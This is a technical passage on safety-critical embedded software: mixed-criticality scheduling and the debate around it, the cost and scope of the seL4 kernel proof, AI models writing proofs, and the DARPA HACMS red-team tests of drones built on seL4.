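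To measure the benefit, Vestal multiplied all the execution times by the same factor and found the largest factor at which every task still met its deadline. Matching the estimates to each task's level made room for 11% more work in the first system, without changing how the processor ran the tasks, but only 2% more in the other two. Those two gained 42% and 59% when he also cut some critical tasks into short slices, which let them run at high priority without holding up quicker tasks for long. Vestal called the results suggestive but not conclusive and noted that someone would have to make sure certification processes could accept the method.

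Vestal's method saves mostly on hardware, not assurance, because it lets developers run more code on the same processor. Vestal argued that parts, weight and power usually cost more than engineering over a product's life.

### Adaptive mixed criticality

Baruah, Burns and Davis (2011), in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, turned Vestal's idea into a scheme called adaptive mixed criticality (AMC). It has two levels of criticality, high and low. Each high-criticality task has an optimistic estimate, C(LO), and a conservative one, C(HI). A low-criticality task needs only C(LO). The kernel follows these rules:

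1. The system starts in its low mode, where all tasks run in order of priority.
2. The kernel times every job, meaning one run of a task. If a job uses up its C(LO) without finishing, the kernel switches to high mode.
3. In high mode, the kernel drops all low-criticality work and runs only the high-criticality tasks.
4. The kernel can return to low mode later, for example when no high-criticality job is waiting.

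If every job stays within its C(LO), all tasks meet their deadlines. If a job exceeds its C(LO), the high-criticality tasks still meet their deadlines as long as none of them exceeds its C(HI).

To establish this, engineers calculate each task's response time, the longest time from when a job becomes ready to when it finishes. For task *i* in low mode:

*R*ᵢ(LO) = *C*ᵢ(LO) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ(LO)/*T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ(LO)

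The sum covers every task *j* with higher priority than *i*, and *T*ⱼ is that task's period, the shortest time between its jobs. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to give the number of times task *j* can interrupt task *i*. The response time appears on both sides, so the engineer starts with the task's own execution time and recalculates until the answer stops changing. The calculation for high mode is similar but includes only the high-criticality tasks, with their C(HI) values.

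A system can meet every deadline in both modes and still miss one during the switch between them. Baruah and colleagues therefore added a third calculation, known as AMC-rtb, for each high-criticality task:

*R*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ(LO)/*T*ₖ⌉ × *C*ₖ(LO)

Here *j* stands for the high-criticality tasks with higher priority than *i*, and *k* for the low-criticality ones. The last term uses *R*ᵢ(LO) because low-criticality tasks can interrupt a job only up to that time. If the job has not finished by then, an overrun must have delayed it, and the kernel has already dropped the low-criticality tasks.

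### A worked example

Suppose two tasks share a processor:

| Task | Period and deadline | C(LO) | C(HI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low criticality | 4 ms | 2 ms | – |
| High criticality | 10 ms | 3 ms | 5 ms |

If the high task has priority, the low task has to wait for it. Even if the high task takes only 3 ms, the low task finishes at 3 + 2 = 5 ms and misses its 4 ms deadline.

Alternatively, the low task could have priority because its deadline is shorter. If the kernel never drops it, the high task's response time *R* is 5 + ⌈*R*/4⌉ × 2. Iterating from *R* = 5 gives 9 and then settles at 11, so the high task can finish at 11 ms, after its 10 ms deadline.

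AMC keeps the second order of priority but drops the low task after an overrun. In low mode, the low task responds in 2 ms. The high task's response time is 3 + ⌈*R*/4⌉ × 2, which settles at 7 ms. The third calculation then gives:

*R* = 5 + ⌈7/4⌉ × 2 = 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 ms

Both tasks now meet their deadlines in low mode, and the high task also meets its deadline if it needs the full 5 ms. The next table shows that case, with both tasks ready at the start.

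| Time | AMC | Without dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | Low task | Low task |
| 2–4 ms | High task | High task |
| 4–6 ms | Low task | Low task |
| 6–7 ms | High task, which reaches its C(LO) at 7 ms | High task |
| 7–8 ms | High task | High task |
| 8–9 ms | High task, which finishes at 9 ms | Low task |
| 9–10 ms | None | Low task |
| 10–11 ms | High task's next job | High task, which finishes 1 ms late |

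The failure without dropping is partly due to the fixed priorities. Together the tasks need 2/4 + 5/10 = 100% of the processor, and a scheduler that always ran the job with the nearest deadline could meet all their deadlines. But if C(HI) were 6 ms, they would need 110%, and no scheduler could guarantee both in full. AMC could still guarantee the high task, which would finish at 6 + 4 = 10 ms, exactly at its deadline.

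### How much AMC gains

Baruah and colleagues tested the schemes on randomly generated sets of tasks and recorded what percentage of the sets each scheme could guarantee. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, reproduce a graph for sets of 20 tasks, in which half the tasks on average had high criticality and every C(HI) was twice the C(LO). From worst to best, the schemes were:

1. Priority in order of criticality.
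2. Vestal's original scheme, with no timing of jobs as they run.
3. A static scheme, in which the kernel stops each low-criticality task at its C(LO) but does not drop the others.
4. AMC-rtb.
5. AMC-max, a more detailed calculation for AMC that considers each moment at which the switch could happen.

The order follows mathematically, because each scheme can guarantee every task set that the previous one can. The experiment measures how often the differences matter. Burns and Davis conclude that AMC-max gains too little over AMC-rtb to justify the extra effort in most cases.

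The experiment probably overstates AMC's advantage. It used a single processor, and the analysis ignored the time that switching takes and any waiting for shared resources. Doubling the execution time also leaves a lot of reserve to recover, whereas the enforced limits in Vestal's three systems averaged between 21% and 72% above the longest observed runs.

Priority by criticality can also be very inefficient. Researchers measure this with a speedup factor, which is how much faster a processor must be for a method to schedule every set of jobs that an ideal method could. Burns and Davis report a fixed-priority method with a factor of about 1.62 for a finite set of jobs with two criticality levels. Priority by criticality has no finite factor. For example, if a low-criticality job with a 1 ms deadline must wait for a high-criticality job that takes 100 ms, the processor would need to be more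 than 100 times as fast.

### The effect on isolation

The extra capacity comes with weaker isolation. In the ARINC 653 example, flight control keeps its windows whatever the maintenance program does. Under AMC, the high task's response-time calculation includes the low task's period and execution time. If a new version of the low task needed 2.6 ms instead of 2 ms, the high task's response time in low mode would rise from 7 ms to 10.8 ms, and the high task would miss its deadline without any overrun. An ARINC 653 integrator can often fit a longer program into idle time without moving the critical windows.

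Esper, Nelissen and colleagues made this their main objection in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model* (2015). They compared the research with DO-178C, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 and the automotive standard ISO 26262. Like the avionics rules, IEC 61508 requires the highest level for all the software unless the parts are independent in space and time, but it also lets developers show that they control any violation of independence. It accepts priority scheduling and enforced time limits as ways to achieve independence in time, so it does not rule out everything in AMC. But Esper and colleagues saw a high risk that an authority would reject a design in which less critical tasks affect when critical ones run.

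AMC also isolates low-criticality tasks from each other less well than fixed windows. Under its rules, an overrun by any task triggers the switch, so one low-criticality program stuck in a loop makes the kernel drop all the others. Under ARINC 653, a stuck maintenance program wastes only its own time. The static scheme avoids this problem because it stops only the task that overran.

The certified core also has to include the code that switches modes and, as Baruah and colleagues point out, the software that times the jobs. The extra code is probably small, but engineers would have to show that it always drops the right tasks in time.

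In the workshop paper *How to Build a Mixed-Criticality System in Industry* (2019), Jiang, who worked at both the University of York and the chip maker Renesas, explained why dropping a task may not be enough. The task may already have sent requests to a device, and these can wait in hardware buffers that the kernel cannot clear quickly. A critical task that needs the same device then has to wait behind them. Jiang argued that the hardware would need a way to cancel such requests.

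### Why low criticality does not mean unimportant

AMC drops tasks according to their criticality, so its safety depends on what criticality means. Graydon and Bate found that researchers used the word for an assurance level, for the consequence of missing a deadline, and for confidence in a WCET estimate. These can differ for the same task. A task might need a high assurance level because a wrong answer could kill someone, even though a late answer would do no harm. In a combat drone, de-icing might matter less during a dogfight than in normal flight, but the engineers' confidence in its WCET estimate would not change. Graydon and Bate proposed calling the consequence of an overrun "importance" and trust in an estimate "confidence".

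The difference is especially clear in cars. ISO 26262 has four levels, from A (the least strict) to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how well people can control it. In one of Jiang's examples, a task in the highest severity class is only Level A because the situation is rare and fairly controllable. Another task, in the lowest of the three severity classes, is Level B because the situation is common and hard to control. AMC would drop the first task to protect the second, although losing the first could do more harm.

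This objection is weaker in civil aviation, where the assurance level depends only on the worst consequence of failure. But that consequence may come from a malfunction rather than a loss of function. A Level A program might be dangerous when it gives wrong commands but harmless when it stops, while the loss of a Level C program could seriously burden the crew. The kernel therefore cannot determine from assurance levels which program the aircraft can do without.

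Critical functions may also depend on data from less critical ones. Developers told Graydon and Bate in confidence that they sometimes build systems this way, and that they justify it by designing the critical function to cope with bad or missing data until the system restarts the source. That justification fails if the kernel never restarts the source. Graydon and Bate wrote that it "strains credulity" that a system would never again need the tasks it had dropped.

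Dropping less critical tasks can also undermine safety requirements that automotive developers have split between components. In *Bridging the Pragmatic Gaps for Mixed-Criticality Systems in the Automotive Industry*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain that a Level D requirement can be split into one Level C and one Level A requirement, so that two tasks fulfil the original requirement together. If the system drops all Level A tasks, the Level C task keeps running, but the Level D requirement may no longer be met.

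In *Mixed Criticality Systems-A History of Misconceptions?*, Ernst and Di Natale (2016) concluded that industry and much of the research community seemed to be pursuing different goals. According to Jiang, they argued that dropping tasks of any level could have disastrous consequences in an industrial system.

Researchers have often defended the practice as graceful degradation, which IEC 61508 recommends. Esper and colleagues reply that the standard's example is different. In it, a hardware failure leaves too little capacity to run everything, so the system gives up error logging to keep its control functions. The example also ranks functions by priority, not by assurance level. Esper and colleagues recommend that a system suspend only non-critical tasks after an overrun.

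They also suggest that cost contributed to the misunderstanding. The standards are expensive, so many academics relied on other academics' descriptions of them, and errors spread from paper to paper.

### Disagreement over the evidence

The standards do not give each assurance level its own method for estimating worst-case execution time (WCET). DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, asked developers to review worst-case timing at all but the lowest levels. Graydon and Bate found that none of the common standards clearly defined how much confidence was enough, and they thought it unlikely that a project with five levels would use five estimation methods. Esper and colleagues add that more rigorous testing could even make an estimate less pessimistic.

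Some researchers have tried to use probabilities to connect confidence and execution time. They choose a time limit that a task should exceed no more often than a target rate, such as once in a billion hours. Esper and colleagues object that these targets apply to whole system functions, including hardware, and that nobody has explained why they should apply to software alone. According to DO-178C, the methods available in 2011 for predicting software reliability did not give results that deserved confidence.

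Graydon and Bate proposed a more modest use for mixed-criticality scheduling, as part of a developer's argument that partitions are sound. The developer could use it to show that critical tasks have enough time even though the team estimated the other tasks' WCETs from tests. The authority would still judge the estimates for the critical tasks as it does now. Graydon and Bate also wanted researchers to specify what happens when a critical task exceeds even its conservative estimate, a case that AMC's guarantee does not cover.

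### The researchers' replies

Researchers responded in part by narrowing their claims. Baruah (2018) set out to define the theory's scope and limitations in *Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory*. In *Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory*, Baruah and Burns (2019) wrote that the theory had originally dealt only with verification before a system runs, so many of its algorithms coped rather poorly with problems at run time.

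An example from the 2011 paper illustrates verification before run time. A designer is confident that each of three jobs takes at most 1 unit of time, but the certification authority wants to allow 1.5 units for the two critical ones. AMC can schedule the jobs so that all three meet their deadlines if the designer is right, and the two critical ones still do if the authority is right. The system drops the third job only if the designer's estimate was wrong. This makes the drop rule easier to defend, since the designer never expects the system to use it, but the safety assessment still has to consider what happens if the system drops the job.

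The researchers also changed their vocabulary. Early papers described a switch to high mode as a rise in the system's criticality level, which confused engineers who use "level" to mean how rigorously software was developed. Jiang reports that later papers use "system mode" instead, and Burns and Davis note that some papers call the low mode "normal". Burns suggested renaming the field "multi-model systems", because its central idea is to analyse one system under several sets of assumptions. Burns and Davis doubted that a new name would catch on so late.

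A more substantial change was to reduce low-criticality work after an overrun instead of dropping it. In the worked example, suppose the low task has a shorter version that takes 1 ms. The overrun at 7 ms then switches the low task to this version, which runs from 8 to 9 ms, and the high task finishes at 10 ms, its deadline. This works only if the shorter version does something useful, and the developer has to write and verify it.

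The system can also recover quickly. In the original example, the high task finishes at 9 ms and leaves the processor idle, so the kernel can return to low mode at once. The low task loses one job and resumes at 12 ms. Yet Burns and Davis wrote in 2022 that in most papers with modes, the system could still move only towards higher criticality.

Jiang proposes a way to choose which tasks to drop. Before the system runs, engineers analyse what would happen if each task stopped. They keep every task whose loss could be catastrophic, along with every task that those tasks depend on. The kernel can drop the rest. This answers the objection about importance, but it adds another safety analysis and may leave little to drop.

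### How far the gap has narrowed

The two sides now differ more about practice than about terms. According to Jiang, researchers had published almost 300 papers on mixed-criticality systems by 2019, but he knew of no safety standard that defined the mode switch. He also found that the three largest suppliers of automotive chips designed their safety products to meet the highest level throughout, with no special support for mixing levels. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues, some of them at the chip designer ARM, proposed three architectures to close the gap. All three first separate the software with virtual machines or hardware protection.

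Avionics tools still follow the older approach. For example, the German Aerospace Center's 2025 method for generating configurations has no second estimate of execution time and no mode switch.

Reusing the time that critical tasks leave over is the part of the theory closest to existing practice, and engineers already relied on it when Vestal collected his data. An authority could plausibly accept more of this if the system dropped only functions with no effect on safety, as Esper and colleagues recommended. This restriction would limit the gain on an airliner, because a designer could not assume that the aircraft can do without fuel management or landing gear, for example, whenever another program runs too long.

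## The proof of the seL4 microkernel and what it cost

Testing cannot show that a kernel is free of errors, and the KSOS team managed only illustrative proofs about its code. In 2009 Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, finished a machine-checked proof covering most of the C code of the seL4 kernel. The group also recorded the effort, so seL4 is evidence of how much work it takes to prove the isolating part of a certified core.

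### A microkernel and its capabilities

In a system like Linux, the kernel includes file systems, network software and device drivers. A microkernel instead runs these as ordinary programs, each in its own memory, so that a faulty driver cannot damage the rest of the system.

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines (*seL4*, 2026). At that rate, an unverified kernel of this size would still contain 10 to 36 bugs. Commercial microkernels such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities.

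seL4 provides threads, memory mapping, messages, signals and interrupt delivery, but no policy about which programs may use them. Rushby's separation kernel gave each program a fixed area of memory and fixed channels. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain that seL4's mechanisms are deliberately more general, so designers can build that arrangement or a more flexible one.

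Programs get access through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a thread or a page of memory, with a set of rights over it. Suppose a maintenance program has to report faults to a displays program:

1. The system's designer creates an endpoint, a kernel object that carries messages. The maintenance program gets a capability to send to it, and the displays program gets one to receive from it.
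2. To send a report, the maintenance program calls the kernel and names its capability.
3. The kernel checks that the capability includes the right to send, and delivers the message.
4. If the maintenance program tries to write to flight control's memory, it has no capability to name, so the kernel refuses.

The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, where programs cannot forge them. A program can pass on a capability with the same or fewer rights, and the owner can later revoke it.

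Capabilities also control the memory that the kernel uses. When the system starts, the kernel gives all the free memory to the first program, which shares it out. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory for the kernel's records of that thread. A faulty maintenance program that creates thousands of threads therefore uses up only its own share.

### What each theorem states

The proof starts from an abstract specification, which states what every kernel call should do. Below it is an executable model, which adds the data structures and algorithms, and below that is the C code. Let B(X) be the set of all the behaviours that X allows. The verifiers proved that:

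B(C code) ⊆ B(executable model) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

The seL4 proof shows functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. This rules out crashes, buffer overflows and similar errors, because the specification allows none of them. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checked every step, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the proof.

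The compiler could still turn correct C into faulty machine code. A separate set of tools therefore proves binary correctness, which means that the machine code behaves as the first proof assumes the C code does. The verifiers did not try to prove the compiler itself correct because it has hundreds of thousands of lines.

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The verifiers therefore also proved three theorems about a policy that lists what each program may do to the others. In the example, the policy lets the maintenance program send to the displays program and do nothing else outside its own partition.

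Authority confinement means that no program can gain more access than the policy allows, whatever sequence of calls the programs make. The maintenance program, for example, cannot acquire a capability to flight control's memory.

Integrity means that a program can change only what the policy allows, even through system calls. The maintenance program can affect at most its own partition and the displays program's message buffer and thread state. It can still put a false report in that buffer.

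Confidentiality means that a program gets no information about another without permission. The inclusion above is not enough to extend this theorem from the specification to the C code. If the specification allowed two outcomes, the code's choice between them could depend on a secret and still satisfy the specification. As in Rushby's proof of separability, the verifiers have to compare runs with different secrets.

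### What the proofs assume

The theorems hold only if the system is set up properly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, isolated programs must not have write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between groups of threads that the kernel schedules as separate domains. It would be easy to make mistakes when setting this up by hand. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, notes that even a trivial program with two communicating parts needs more than 50 capabilities. Developers can instead describe the parts and connections they want and have tools generate the capabilities. A further proof covers the program that installs the capabilities at start-up, but in Klein and colleagues' account it applied to a precise model of that program and not yet to its code.

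Other assumptions concern things below or beside the verified C code:

- The processor works as its manual describes.
- The assembly code, the boot code and the code that manages the caches are correct.
- Devices that access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel. Hardware can restrict such devices, but no verified configuration yet includes the code that controls this hardware.
- Programs do not leak secrets through timing, which the confidentiality theorem does not cover.

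Most of the proofs also apply only to particular boards and settings, and all of them apply only to a single processor core. The table shows the best-covered configuration of each architecture in 2026, based on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and newer announcements in its *seL4 News*.

| Processor architecture | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
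|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, confidentiality in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, except a faster message path | Proved | Proved, but not in the current list |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except a faster message path | Not listed | Not listed |

The binary proof for RISC-V was the first for any 64-bit architecture, according to RISC-V International. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm needed new techniques because the kernel there also supports virtual processors and floating-point calculations. Barry (2026), of the verification company Proofcraft, explained in a talk that the data for both sits in physical registers and may remain there when the kernel switches programs.

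Time partitioning has weaker support than space partitioning. A newer configuration of seL4 can limit a program to, for example, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10. Proofcraft finished proving this version's C code correct on RISC-V in 2026, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. The proof shows that the kernel implements these limits as specified. To show that a flight-control program meets its deadlines, engineers still need worst-case execution times for the program and the kernel. Researchers analysed the kernel's timing soundly for an older Arm processor, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings they relied on. Heiser reports that his group has recently re-established the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

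Experience suggests that it matters a great deal which code the proof covers. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The Foundation has a stake in this claim, although anyone can inspect the code and its history.

A more serious defect became public in July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes how a program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm by mapping a page of memory, removing the table that made the page accessible, and then having the kernel perform cache maintenance on the page. The kernel did not check that the page was still accessible. The defect was in every earlier version and affected verified configurations, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works. Systems built with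 the Foundation's two main component tools were safe because those tools do not give programs the necessary capabilities.

The proof was correct, but an aircraft maker would have been mistaken to take "verified" to mean "cannot crash". The trusted computing base for memory separation still includes the code that the proof assumes is correct, the hardware and the configuration.

### What the proof cost

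Published figures for the effort vary because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,700 lines of C | The whole kernel in 2009, apart from 600 lines of assembly |
| 7,500 lines of C | The part the proof covered, without the boot code |
| 25 person-years | Design, documentation, implementation and verification, including new research, tools and libraries |
| 20 person-years | Verification, including reusable proof libraries |
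| 11 person-years | The proof of this particular kernel |
| 200,000 lines of proof | All the proof files, including some that tools generated |
| 165,000 lines of proof | The part people wrote by hand |

The first three rows come from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The others come from Heiser's blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, where he complains that researchers keep citing 20 person-years and 200,000 lines as the cost of verifying seL4. Despite his correction, his colleagues at Trustworthy Systems still describe all 200,000 lines as manually written, and Heiser himself used that number, next to the 11 person-years, in 2026.

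Of the 11 person-years, 8 went into connecting the abstract specification to the executable model and 3 into connecting the model to the C code, so most of the work was on checking the design rather than the details of C. The C verification still found 144 bugs. Testing and student projects had found 16 before it began in earnest.

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, calculated that the correctness proof cost $362 per line of code and the security proofs $78. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified under Common Criteria EAL6, the second-highest level of an international security standard. For 8,700 lines, the proofs together come to about $3.8 million, compared with $8.7 million at the EAL6 rate. They estimated that a team could do similar work again for about $200 per line.

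The comparison favours seL4 more than it should. The $1,000 figure covers design, implementation and certification, while the seL4 figures are for proofs that no authority had to accept. The $1,000 is also a rule of thumb, and half of the paper's writers worked for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4. Heiser's 2019 slides give 12 person-years and $350 per line, which implies a rate of about $254,000 per person-year. At that rate, all 25 person-years would have cost about $730 per line. Even then, the proof looks no more expensive than conventional high-assurance work, and it gives stronger evidence about the code it covers.

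That evidence does not automatically count towards a certificate. Potts and colleagues point out that DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, but they wanted more changes to certification rules so that developers would not have to test what they had already proved.

### Why proof effort grows faster than size

The earlier cost model used the same cost for every top-level line, but research by Matichuk and colleagues in 2015 suggests that this is wrong for proofs. Heiser reports that they found the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. He considers this intuitive. To prove that a call preserves some property, the verifier has to consider all the data that could affect the property and all the other code that could change that data, and both grow with the system.

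The effort a proof takes depends more on the size of the specification than on the size of the code. For example, a specification for a sorting function might require only that it return a list of the right length in increasing order. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. Proving that the output contains exactly the original numbers requires a longer specification and much more work, even though the code is the same.

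Heiser compares seL4 with two other systems that people verified largely by hand. The last column scales seL4's proof by the square of the specification size:

| System | Specification | Actual proof | Proof predicted from seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 165,000 lines | – |
| SeKVM | 1,700 lines | 24,000 lines | about 20,000 lines |
| CertiKOS | 1,400 lines | 95,000 lines | about 13,500 lines |

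The rule fits SeKVM well but CertiKOS badly, whose proof is seven times as long as predicted. Three systems are too few to establish the rule, and the original finding was about proofs people write interactively, so it may not hold for fully automatic tools. But if the rule is even roughly right, large certified cores are impractical. A kernel five times the size of seL4, with a specification five times as large, would need about 25 times the effort, or 275 person-years.

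It also gives a strong reason to divide software before verifying it. Let S be the size of the specification, and let the cost be proportional to S². If engineers divide the system into *k* equal modules, each has a specification of size S/*k*, and the total cost is proportional to:

*k* × (S/*k*)² = S²/*k*

Four modules would thus cost a quarter as much as the undivided system. Heiser warns that this is much too optimistic. The modules' specifications will be longer in total than the original, because each must describe how its module interacts with the others. If they are longer by a factor *g*, the cost becomes *g*²S²/*k*. With four modules and *g* = 1.5, the cost is 56% of the original, and with *g* = 2 the saving disappears. The verifiers must also prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

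Heiser thinks dividing seL4 itself would save little. He jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left after removing everything easy, and the parts that remain are closely connected. For instance, before the kernel deletes a page table, it has to account for every capability, thread and memory mapping that might refer to that table. A large part of the proof therefore concerns invariants, which are properties of the whole kernel that every call must preserve.

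The software above the kernel is much easier to divide into parts, because the kernel keeps them separate. Heiser's group is building an operating system, LionsOS, from such parts, most of them under 500 lines. One network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify parts this small individually, and the group expects to finish verifying the system in 2027. The effort of proving the kernel would then stay fixed, while each further trusted part would add a modest amount of work.

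### Use and upkeep

seL4 is already in commercial use. The Chinese carmaker NIO introduced it in its ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since extended it to other models. MEP uses it in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and it also runs in national security systems. None of Heiser's examples is an airliner's flight controls. In the DARPA HACMS programme, engineers used it to protect military and research vehicles from cyber attacks.

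The kernel is hard to use because developers have to supply their own drivers, file systems and networking. Heiser writes that most successful deployments involved seL4's creators or several graduates of his university. He thinks operating systems such as LionsOS are now removing this barrier.

Every change to verified code also requires a change to the proof. Rerunning the proof shows at once whether a change breaks an earlier guarantee. But the proof files have grown from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and well over a million in 2026, while the kernel has stayed at roughly 10,000 lines. The proof has grown because it includes new theorems and covers new processors and features.

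Proofs often lag far behind the code. In October 2019, Heiser's slides gave the end of that year as the target for verifying the configuration with processor-time limits, but the C proof for the first architecture arrived in 2026. Lack of money was part of the problem, as the same slides marked several other proofs as "unfunded". The seL4 Foundation's 2024 presentation *sel4 verification* counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. In September 2023, the project's steering committee agreed to publish clearly marked releases without the binary check, according to the seL4 Foundation's *tsc meeting 2023 09 12* (2023). Somebody therefore has to keep the proof up to date, like a certification package, and a manufacturer has to check which version and processor it covers.

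### Proofs written by AI

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects any wrong step, so engineers need not trust the model. seL4 has become a common test. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes giving two general reasoning models a theorem about the validity of kernel objects. Both identified the theorem as coming from seL4, but neither could correctly use a standard proof command that works out what must be true before a piece of code runs, even after several rounds of corrections based on the checker's error messages.

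Specialised systems do much better. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*, lists Stepwise, a March 2026 system that proved 77.6% of its seL4 test theorems. Isabelle's conventional automatic tool, Sledgehammer, proved 40.3%, and two earlier systems based on language models proved less than 8%. *PROMISE* (2026) introduces another test, with 223 theorems from the seL4 proofs, and counts a success only if Isabelle can replay the whole proof.

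The 78% success rate doesn't measure how much of the work AI could have done, because the test theorems come from a finished project in which people had already chosen the specification, the invariants and the intermediate results. The remaining 22% may include the longest proofs. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so a model may have seen some of them during training. On the other hand, Stepwise used versions of Mistral and Qwen3, and stronger models have appeared since.

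RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a larger project on ordinary software that Anthropic reported in October 2026. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used its Claude model to turn existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate checker, Rocq, verified the proofs against RISC-V machine code. The work also exposed bugs that testers had missed for years.

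This project covers far more code than seL4, but its theorems are much weaker. For example, a proof that a sorting function never crashes doesn't show that it sorts correctly. The project also dealt only with single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, whereas a kernel has to handle interrupts and control the hardware.

AI may reduce the work of maintaining proofs sooner than the work of creating them for a new kernel. After a small change to the code, the specification and most of the invariants already exist, and many repairs resemble earlier proofs. If these repairs took little effort, the Foundation could extend the proofs to more processors and verify releases sooner. Engineers would still have to decide what the specification should require and check the proofs' assumptions. Anthropic has contributed there too, by reporting some of the defects that seL4 version 17.0.0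 fixed in code outside the proofs.

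## The DARPA HACMS vehicles: a verified kernel under attack, 2012 to 2017

From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which investigated whether a vehicle built around the seL4 kernel could withstand skilled attackers and whether engineers who had not written the kernel's proof could build one. The proof does not directly answer either question. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as functionally correct and having the appropriate safety and security properties. Only some of the software on the finished vehicles met that standard, so the results provide considerable evidence of how much partitioning can protect a system that is mostly unproved.

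### The design of the experiment

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. The two aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter, which all the researchers could use, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

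The programme's final version of each aircraft had two main computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and moved its controls. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, managed the route and ran the camera. An attacker who took over the mission computer could therefore send commands to the flight computer.

A team of professional attackers, the Red Team, assessed the aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. They had six weeks for each assessment, with all the source code and documentation. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also attended design meetings. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and focused on remote attacks, because these can reach many vehicles at once.

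Klein and colleagues report that in 2013 the Red Team could have crashed the original helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised it in less than an hour because of configuration and memory problems involving third-party components.

### Four steps to retrofit an old system

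The helicopter's mission software consisted of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, with no internal protection between its parts. Rewriting and verifying all of it was out of the question. Klein and colleagues compare their alternative to reinforcing an existing building against earthquakes. It has four steps:

1. Put the old system, including Linux, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an attacker who gets in still controls everything that matters. It only prepares for the next step.
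2. Split the system into several virtual machines, with only the communication channels they need. More partitions give finer isolation, but they also add communication delays and engineering work.
3. Rebuild the critical parts as small native programs that run directly on seL4. An attacker then has much less code to exploit, because these programs no longer have Linux underneath them.
4. Analyse the whole system, using what is known about each part and about the channels between them.

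The first step on the helicopter took place in Phase 1. In Phase 2, Boeing separated the flight management software from the camera control software and rebuilt the flight management part. It also added a program to authenticate messages from the ground and another to check which commands each ground station was allowed to give. The camera software and the data recorder stayed on Linux, in separate virtual machines. Keeping them on Linux saved effort and gave the Red Team a place to launch attacks from.

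### From a diagram to a running system

The fourth step is easiest when the system's layout restricts how its parts can communicate. Suppose the only route from the radio to the flight computer passes through the authentication program. To show that the flight computer never acts on a forged command, engineers then need to trust that program and the isolation around it, but not the camera software.

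Such a layout can be drawn with a handful of boxes and arrows, but the running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The researchers used a tool called CAmkES to generate these objects and capabilities, along with the message-passing code, from a description of the programs and their connections.

CAmkES also generates proofs. One shows that the capabilities allow the same connections between programs as the description does. Another shows that calling a function in a different program through the generated code has the same effect as calling it locally, but this proof covered only one of the tool's three kinds of connection. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, adds that the second proof assumes valid generated code at both ends. The proof therefore does not cover messages from a Linux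 machine that an attacker controls, so the receiving program has to check those itself.

Knowing the routes is still not enough to show that the system follows rules about its behaviour. For this, the researchers wrote a contract for each program, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE then tried to prove:

A ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ G

Here A is what the whole system assumes about its surroundings, G₁ to Gₙ are the programs' guarantees, and G is the guarantee wanted for the whole system. AGREE must also prove that each program's assumptions hold. If a proof fails, the tool produces an example in which the system breaks the rule.

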